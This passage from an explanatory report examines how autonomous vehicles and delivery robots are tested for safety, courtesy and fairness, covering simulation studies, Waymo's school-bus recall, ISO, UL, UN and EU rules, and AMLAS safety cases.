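| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

A pass means only that there was no collision. In 6 of the 150 crosswalk runs, the car drove into the space less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. Liu and colleagues classify these runs as aggressive and warn that near misses erode other road users' confidence. Autoware also overreacted in most runs where another car cut in, and they note that unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash.

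Distances and times are only a rough measure of whether a machine is considerate, and some researchers ask people directly. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, had participants score robots that moved among people. Participants generally preferred robots that combined a conventional navigation program with behaviour imitated from humans over robots that used either alone. Such scores help with validation because people can mark a robot down for behaviour that no written requirement covers.

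#### Making rare events common

For whole journeys, the Michigan team simulated a small town with traffic lights, roundabouts and other cars whose drivers occasionally make human errors. Ordinary simulated traffic would be almost as uneventful as real traffic, so the team used importance sampling. The simulator makes dangerous events much more common, then gives each one less weight in the final estimate. The weight is

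W = P ÷ q,

where P is the event's probability in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation.

For example, if pedestrians step out in front of the delivery robot in 1 encounter in 10,000, the simulator could raise this to 1 in 10 and give each such encounter a weight of 0.001. If the robot then comes too close in 20 of 1,000 simulated encounters, and a pedestrian stepped out in all 20, its estimated violation rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 50,000 encounters to produce a single violation.

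The calculation corrects for the exaggeration, but the estimate is still wrong if P is wrong. If pedestrians really step out once in 2,000 encounters, the robot's true violation rate is five times the estimate.

After about 3,500 simulated laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles, so Autoware's rate is roughly a thousand times higher. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had designed a test for. When another car edged into a roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then froze, but only if the two cars were in one particular relative position. The developers have since fixed the fault, but it casts doubt on the skills test's assumption that a car which passes one case will pass similar ones.

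In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car approaching from the side. That car faced a red light, but Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that the car would drive straight through. Autoware also did not give way to aggressive drivers whenever it had priority, which led to several crashes. Autoware was legally in the right, but Liu and colleagues argue that it should have been more cautious.

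#### When to believe a simulation

As evidence that its simulation is realistic, the team reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the method adjusts the frequency of human errors until the simulated crashes match real statistics, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. Correct predictions for a town whose records were not used in the adjustment would be stronger evidence. The team had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times.

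The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true positions of everything around it, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. They acknowledge this gap and the difficulty of simulating human behaviour over long periods.

Track tests avoid some of these problems, but there are few of them. The team drove a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software towards a dummy car turning left in five tests and a dummy child crossing the road in five more. The Tesla passed all ten. If these had been random encounters, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

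The team tested whole journeys on the track by having a real car running Autoware respond to virtual street traffic. This lets testers stage a crash without hurting anyone. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light, and the real car braked too late to avoid a collision.

Only one of the 14 skills, stopping at a red light, tests obedience to traffic law. Liu and colleagues call for more such tests, but their list does not include passing a stopped school bus.

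### Testing the parts separately

A company can retest less if it tests each component against that component's contract. When it changes the camera software, for example, it has to retest only the parts that changed. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, tracks which evidence supports which claim and combines the results.

Combining guarantees for separate components gives a weaker guarantee for the whole machine. If the perception system and the brakes each meet their contracts at least 99% of the time, the two together are sure to work only 98% of the time, because in the worst case their failures never coincide. Confidence also falls, because the confidence levels are multiplied together. Ten components that each work 99% of the time, with 99% confidence, support only a claim that the whole machine works 90% of the time, with 90% confidence. The guarantee for a machine with many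 reliable components can therefore be weak even if the machine works well.

Proof can make up for some of this loss. In the emergency-brake example, the proof covers every scene in which the radar and laser guarantees both apply. If that is true of 8,000 out of 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, the engineers need to simulate only the other 2,000. If none of those fail, the upper bound on inaccurate readings is 3 in 10,000, one-fifth of the bound that 2,000 simulations would normally give.

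Writing the proofs used to take the most work. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for a drone of similar complexity in a few minutes. No one has to trust the AI, because each statement to be proved is generated from the contract and a separate program checks the proof.

### Benchmarks of common-sense danger

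Distance and crash tests do not cover dangers that depend on what the objects are, such as a robot putting a hot pan within a toddler's reach. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether the models that plan a robot's actions recognise such dangers. It uses situations generated from robots' photographs and hospital injury reports, and compares the models' answers with people's judgements. In DeepMind's own tests, the best combination of model and written rules agreed with people 84.3% of the time. A second version later that year added video and questions about physical limits, such as how much a robot can lift.

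These benchmarks are easy to repeat after each software update, so they are a good way to notice that a new model has got worse. They are limited as evidence about a machine because they score answers rather than physical actions. A model can answer a question about a pan correctly and still control an arm that knocks it over. The benchmarks also tend to weight every question equally, so a model with a high score may still fail in a situation that a particular robot faces every day.

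### Crash records of robotaxi fleets

Waymo has the most field data. Its vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation file from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo's crash record looks very good by the company's own figures. In BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the company says its vehicles have 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), it says they have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

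In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles traveled with no human driver. They found that the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had in the same cities.

Waymo employees did the research, but the company has to report its crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check many of them. Crash rates for human drivers are harder to measure because they depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many. The comparison also depends on which streets and times it covers, because robotaxis don't drive where and when the average person does.

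Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. That would take nearly three years at two million miles a week. The software would change many times in that period, so a crash rate averaged over several years provides little evidence about last month's release.

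### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. Traffic generally has to stop and wait until the driver turns off the lights and folds the sign away. Children may step out from behind the bus without looking, so the rule protects them even when no driver has seen them.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's file, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side. It passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of the incident. The agency thought there had very likely been others because the fleet drove so many miles.

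#### Two rules in conflict

Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could treat a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and drive the car on to clear the way.

Both rules are considerate, and the cars had followed the first for some time without this happening. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. It changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software began to classify the cars as blocking buses. An accurate test result from July on the cars' behaviour at school buses would no longer have applied by October. A formal ranking of the two rules would have kept the car in place, whatever it predicted about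 the bus.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over making way for it. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The notice lists 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

#### After the fix

School officials in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the officials counted at least three after the update. Waymo declined their request to suspend its service around schools. The company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

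The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident that seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, although the lights were flashing and the stop signs were out, and the car drove past. The investigation is still open. If the preliminary account is right, the November fix was irrelevant to this failure and tests of the driving software alone would have missed it, because the car stopped as it should and then acted on a person's wrong answer.

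Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency has opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March.

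#### Why the crash figures missed it

None of the passes described in the recall notice led to a collision, so they would not appear in any comparison of crash rates. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company told NHTSA that the child's injuries were minor. That event counts as a crash, but it is not clear that the car broke any rule.

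The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Twenty illegal passes without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 14%. The true rate is surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes from experience with human drivers, not from Waymo's record. Even if one pass in 1,000 injured a child, there would be a 98% chance of no injuries in twenty passes.

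Waymo can reasonably argue that people also drive badly around school buses. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, one operated by Waymo and five driven by people. Waymo's safety board considered rates of human violations before deciding on the recall. A robotaxi could well pass fewer buses illegally than the average driver does. Whether that is good enough depends on the comparison a society chooses. It would not be good enough under Britain's draft principles, which compare self-driving vehicles with law-abiding drivers.

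A violation rate would be better evidence than a count. The recall notice gives the number of cars and citations, but not how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fix reduced the rate, or how much evidence the citation-free months since March provide. Those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

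## Safety standards and approval rules, and what they say about values

Waymo reports that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but the cars have also driven past stopped school buses. Whether such a record is good enough depends on what a company must show and to whom. Standards from bodies such as ISO describe accepted engineering practice. Companies mostly follow them voluntarily, although a customer or a court may expect them to. Approval rules are law, and a company cannot sell its machine until it satisfies the authority.

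Carmakers used to justify releasing a driver-assistance system largely by collecting the documents that standards require. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), this is no longer enough for an automated vehicle, and international rules now require an argument that connects the evidence to a claim of safety. Most of the standards below supply parts of that argument.

### Hazards from faults and hazards without them

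ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a bug in its software. The second edition dates from 2018, and ISO has been preparing a third. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity of the possible injury (up to 3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (up to 4) and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three ratings. A total of 7 gives level A, 10 gives level D, and a total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

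A fault that could make a car accelerate towards a pedestrian crossing would rate 3 for severity, because someone could die, and 4 for exposure, because cars approach crossings all the time. If an alert driver could usually brake in time, controllability might rate 2, which gives level C. In a driverless car it would rate 3, which gives level D. Developers must then use the most rigorous methods, and an assessor from outside their department checks their work. A common target for random hardware failures at this level is fewer than one in 100 million hours.

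The process also encourages engineers to trace each requirement to the tests that cover it, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes. Such tracing would be useful for values too, but the process covers a value only if violating it could injure someone. For example, a fault that made a vehicle hold up a queue of pedestrians would have a severity of 0 and so no ASIL.

ISO 21448, first published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera, and either change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates. They must then argue that few unknown hazards remain, so the company chooses an acceptance criterion and converts it into a validation target. If the criterion is at most one injury per million hours, the 3 ÷ n rule gives a target of three million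 hours without an injury.

The standard offers several principles for choosing the criterion. One is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Another is a positive risk balance, which means less harm overall than without the machine. The hypothetical fleet that replaced moped couriers would satisfy this second principle even though it injured more pedestrians.

Both standards are for road vehicles, but a delivery-robot company could borrow their methods. ISO 21448's approach would identify the robot that waits on a kerb ramp as a hazard, because a wheelchair user stuck in the road could be hit. It would probably not identify a problem with a robot that makes everyone on a narrow street step aside, because nobody gets hurt.

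### Standards for AI and for the whole vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. Engineers derive measurable requirements for the AI component from a safety requirement on the vehicle, then specify the data needed to train and test it. They then assemble an argument that the component meets those requirements and keep checking it after release.

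Fairness could matter when a company sets requirements for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the detector must find 99% of people in a test set of 10,000. It finds 99.5% of the 9,900 people on foot, but only 80% of the 100 wheelchair users. It passes with 99.3% overall, but would fail a separate 99% requirement for wheelchair users. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers good reason to add that requirement, since missing a wheelchair user is dangerous, but they still have to think of the group and choose the percentage.

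ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of whole automated vehicles, including those that need no driver within their operational design domain. It replaced an ISO report that grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by eleven companies. One of the white paper's principles was that an automated vehicle's behaviour should be easy for other road users to understand and predict. This is close to courtesy, although the companies included it for safety.

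UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers autonomous products in general, including delivery robots. Its third edition, published in 2023, lists topics such as vulnerable road users, maintenance and software changes. A safety case must address each topic or explain why it does not apply. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the company claims that its robots never wait on ramps, it could count how often they do.

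UL says explicitly that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. A company can include a claim about courtesy in its safety case, and the assessor can then check the supporting evidence, but a safety case without such a claim can still conform.

| Standard | What the company must show | Who checks | What counts as enough | Room for other values |
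|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults do not create unreasonable risk | Assessor independent of the developers | Methods and targets that depend on the ASIL | Only if a violation could injure someone |
| ISO 21448 | Intended behaviour does not create unreasonable risk | The company or an assessor it hires | A criterion the company chooses and justifies | Only if a violation could injure someone |
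| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component meets its safety requirements | The company or an assessor it hires | Targets derived from the vehicle's requirements | Fair detection, as a safety matter |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole automated vehicle is safe | The company or an assessor it hires | Criteria the company justifies | Predictable, lawful driving |
| UL 4600 | The safety case covers the listed topics | Independent assessor | A complete and well-supported argument | Optional claims |

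### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that do all the driving, including those that can hand control back to a person. The forum adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties because its members approve cars in different ways. In most of Europe and in Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall later.

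| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country must write into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | Type-approval authority | Depends on national law |
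| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, awaiting the end of an objection period | Established on 24 June 2026 |

Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). AFP reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that the countries that took part in the vote on Regulation No. 185 approved it unanimously.

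#### When the rules take effect

In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. AFP counted 62 members, so 13 would have to object to stop it, and none of the countries that voted in June opposed it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly said this regulation would enter into force roughly a month after the vote.

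The Global Technical Regulation is on its treaty's register, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country makes it national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US regulator, explains that each treaty member is expected to start that process and to give written reasons if it cannot adopt the text. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its own voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

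China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One provision covers cars that rely on a person to take over when prompted. If that person does not, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

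#### What a manufacturer must show

The UN rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog, describes the process. Auditors first examine the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and control risks from design to retirement. The manufacturer then submits a safety case, with evidence that is expected to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also show that its simulator is realistic enough to trust. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

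GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, presenting the draft in March 2026, explained that it relies more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense for a system that can fail in ways no fixed list of tests would include. For example, Waymo's school-bus fault came with a software update, and a good management system should have triggered new tests after that update. The drawback is that two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

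The vehicle must also comply with traffic law, which includes norms that a crash rate does not measure, such as stopping for school buses. But it is hard to say how much compliance is enough. The UN's separate rules for driver assistance, reproduced on EUR-Lex, state that full compliance "might not be fully achievable" because traffic rules are complex and differ between countries, and leave the driver to make up for this. A driverless car has no such backup, so its manufacturer must either achieve full compliance or persuade an authority that some rate of violations is tolerable.

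#### The competent and careful driver

Britain's draft safety principles use almost the same benchmark. People in the British workshops understood it in different ways, and engineers can too. A text proposed for the UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the benchmark as a general concept. Under this proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no single approach is presumed better.

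The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and two manufacturers both assume that a competent and careful driver brakes at 7 m/s². One assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the other assumes 1 second, both of which are plausible for an attentive person. The driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after 10.4 + 13.8 = 24.2 m, so an automated car that hits the pedestrian fails that benchmark. The driver who takes 1 second needs 27.7 m and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h, so an automated car could do the same and still match the second benchmark.

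The guidance may narrow such differences, but it will probably come after the regulation. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the guidance to the World Forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

#### Who counts as a road user

In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a vehicle had to expect a dog in its lane. Some experts at the meeting called the definition critical and asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

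A car might be designed to detect dogs because hitting one could damage the car, or because the dog itself matters. The car may brake the same way in most cases, but the two reasons could lead to different choices when avoiding the dog means damaging the car, as in the barrier example from Rakow and colleagues. A definition in a technical regulation can therefore settle a question of value with little public debate, although this one came up in a meeting with a public record.

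#### What remains unfinished

The experts have three more years to improve the rules. The first meeting of this phase runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes assessing competent and careful driving and the "societal integration" of automated vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers for the group's October meeting that show how much is still undecided. Japan wants to examine whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Britain proposes to define the kinds of remote support, and perhaps to add requirements for what a car must do when expected help does not come. The Austin incident, in which a car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, suggests that the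 rules should also cover mistaken help.

The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, based on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, which uses the distance to the vehicle ahead, indicated more danger for a crash than for ordinary driving about 88% of the time. Such indicators let authorities identify safety problems before anyone is hurt. But the researchers chose them by how well they detect crashes, so a measure of inconsiderate driving that rarely leads to a crash would score badly.

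In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework that will have to evolve, not a definitive validation of the technology. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not the pavement delivery robot. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that experts who screened the existing vehicle regulations concluded that delivery robots might need consideration as a future category.

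### Where the EU's rules have numbers

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They are more specific than the UN's in some places, and they come closer to a test for values than any other instrument discussed here. A type-approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the manufacturer's documents and runs spot checks and tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains two rules on how the system may prioritize human lives. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also must not prioritize the lives of the vehicle's occupants over those of people outside it. The first rule repeats part of the German ethics commission's 2017 code and makes it a condition of approval.

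An authority could check a hand-written planner for a line of code that uses a person's age. A learned controller has no such line, so a tester would have to run pairs of simulated emergencies that differ only in who is in danger. If the car braked later for older pedestrians in thousands of matched pairs, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment. The regulation states the ban but does not specify a test of this kind or how large a difference is permitted.

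It does attach numbers to giving way. When an automated car turns across oncoming traffic, drivers with priority should not have to slow down. If traffic is too dense for that, the car must at least leave enough time for an oncoming driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². If that driver is travelling at speed v, the minimum time before they would reach the crossing point is

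t = 1.5 + v ÷ (2 × 3).

At 50 km/h this comes to 3.8 seconds, or 53 m. A driver could stop from much closer by braking hard, so besides preventing collisions, the rule limits how much an automated car may inconvenience or alarm someone who has priority, which is a large part of what people mean by courtesy. However, the rule covers only other traffic. When a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the car only has to avoid a collision, so it could comply by stopping 20 cm away. This requirement applies at car speeds up to 60 km/h, if the pedestrian is unobstructed and crossing at 5 km/h or less.

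The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for overall risk. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. To show directly that it meets this rate, a fleet would have to operate for 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles running 12 hours a day would need more than two years to do that, so a manufacturer seeking its first approval has to rely on other evidence.

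The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with human-driven vehicles in similar service. Because this is an average, it would by itself permit a vehicle that made passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe. The rule about people outside the vehicle limits this tradeoff in emergencies, but not in everyday decisions such as how fast to pass a cyclist. Britain's sixth principle directly addresses how risk is distributed, but without giving a number.

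### Robots, aircraft and AI law

Standards for industrial robots provide the best precedent for measuring how people feel about a machine. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers factory robots and includes limits on how hard those that work beside people may press against different parts of the body. Many of these limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Although pain is subjective and varies between people, the study produced limits that a technician can check with a force gauge.

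ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as machines that carry people or help them walk. ISO has been revising it to include other service robots. Another group has been working on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. Cutting the power makes most robots safer, but a walking robot without power may fall on someone, so its designers need a different fallback.

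Two IEEE standards apply to autonomous systems of any kind. IEEE 7009, from 2024, covers fail-safe design. IEEE 7001, approved in 2021, covers transparency and defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. An assessor can check which level a system reaches for each group, so outsiders can compare systems on a value other than safety. The customer or regulator still has to decide which level is enough.

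Aviation certification normally requires engineers to trace every line of software to a requirement, which is impossible for a neural network because its behaviour comes from data. SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been writing a joint process for certifying machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning includes an ethics-based assessment, so the review formally includes values beyond safety, although, as with IEEE 7000, the duty is mainly to consider them.

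The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will probably matter most for delivery robots in Europe. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but an outside body must take part when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The regulation also requires designers to take account of the psychological stress that people may suffer when they interact with a machine or share a space with it. A robot that frightens people could therefore fall short of the requirements even if it never touches or injures anyone. However, the regulation does not specify how to measure this stress or how much is acceptable.

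The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* classes many automated-driving components as high-risk. But the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it next changes those laws. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

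### Is there a test for courtesy or fairness?

An acceptance criterion needs something to measure and a limit on it. The standards and approval rules above supply both for some physical risks and for giving way to oncoming traffic. They can also cover any norm that a legislature has made law, because the vehicle has to obey traffic rules. None of them has a general criterion for courtesy to pedestrians or for a fair distribution of risk.

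A company that wanted to be tested on these would have to write its own criteria. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Value | Measurement | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | Share of encounters in which a pedestrian has to stop or step aside | 1 in 50 |
| Courtesy | Time spent blocking a kerb ramp that somebody wants to use | 0 seconds |
| Fairness | Clearance violations per encounter with wheelchair users, compared with other pedestrians | No higher |
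| Fairness | Share of robot traffic on streets with pavements narrower than 2 m | No more than those streets' share of orders |

Courtesy is specific enough to test, since cameras and maps could supply most of these measurements. The limits are harder to defend. A company could meet the 1 in 50 limit by sending robots out only at night, and a limit that suits a wide avenue might be impossible to meet on a market street. The comparison for wheelchair users would need staged encounters, because a fleet meets too few wheelchair users by chance. Somebody other than the company should decide what "too often" means.

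### A new standard or changes to existing ones

The strongest reason for a dedicated standard is that existing standards define harm as injury. Adding courtesy to ISO 26262 would mean rating a blocked pavement on a scale designed for broken bones and deaths, where it would always rank last. A separate standard could define its own measurements, as IEEE 7001 did for transparency, without weakening the priority of safety. It could also cover machines that no approval system covers well, such as pavement robots, and let a council compare two companies' robots on the same scale.

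Those who prefer to extend existing standards can point to Waymo's trouble with school buses, where two considerate rules interacted dangerously. Conflicts between safety and courtesy requirements are easier to miss when separate teams assess them under different standards. A single hazard analysis would be more likely to find them.

A new standard for values would also take years to finalise, and it would be voluntary unless a legislature adopted it, whereas an amendment to an approval rule applies to every manufacturer. The UN's Global Technical Regulation took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and experts also had to propose 92 amendments to existing regulations to make them fit automated vehicles.

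Limits would also be hard to set in a general standard, because an engineer can infer little about a considerate distance for a bus from one for a drone. A standard that left the numbers to each company would be another process standard, and IEEE 7000 and BS 8611 already fill that role.

Extending the existing rules seems like the better approach for cars. The EU's formula for oncoming traffic could be matched by a rule for pedestrians, such as a minimum time between a person leaving the car's path and the car reaching the crossing. Researchers could set this minimum much as they set the pressure limits for factory robots, by testing volunteers, in this case by staging encounters and recording when the volunteers felt unsafe. The volunteers would have to include older people and wheelchair users, or the limit would not suit them.

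The case for a separate standard is stronger for pavement robots, because there are fewer existing standards to extend. ISO has started one in its 4448 series, on mobile robots in public areas, and published an overview in 2024. Without waiting for the rest of the series, a council that licenses delivery robots could use the permit to require a 1.0 m clearance, ban waiting on kerb ramps and impose a duty to report violations. It could withdraw the permit if the robots do not comply.

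## Building a safety case around a learned constraint

A council can require a 1.0 m clearance in a delivery company's permit, but it still has to decide whether the company's robots will keep to it. The company would use a safety case to argue that they will. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and the aviation, rail and nuclear industries use them too. Engineers in these industries can usually test a machine against a detailed specification. A constraint learned from people's behaviour doesn't have one, so the company also has to explain why anyone should trust what the program learned.

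### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot detects pedestrians in time to stop". Evidence is a trustworthy record of facts, such as the results from 40,000 test images. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to show that the images resemble the pavements where the robot will work. If the images came from a much sunnier city, the results could be accurate and still not support the claim.

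Safety engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The top box contains the main claim, called a goal. A strategy explains how the engineers split that goal into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard. They keep splitting until they can support each goal directly with evidence, called a solution. Other boxes record the context in which a goal holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. A council officer can follow the tree from the main claim down to the test results, and a diamond marks any goal that still needs support.

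Many companies need similar arguments, and reusing one from an earlier safety case saves work. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that reuse can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new machine. An argument about a factory robot, for example, might assume that everyone nearby has had safety training. To reduce this danger, researchers publish patterns, which are trees that keep the general reasoning and leave blanks for the details of a particular machine.

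### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues supply patterns for machine-learned components as part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that first appeared in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each of the method's six stages produces evidence and a piece of the safety argument. Their worked example, which uses illustrative figures, is software that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

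| Stage | What it produces | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | Detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames; report a false sign in under 1% of frames; place signs to within 1.2 m |
| 2. Requirements | Targets for the model's performance and robustness | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
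| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with reasons to trust them | Remove German signs from data meant for British roads; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
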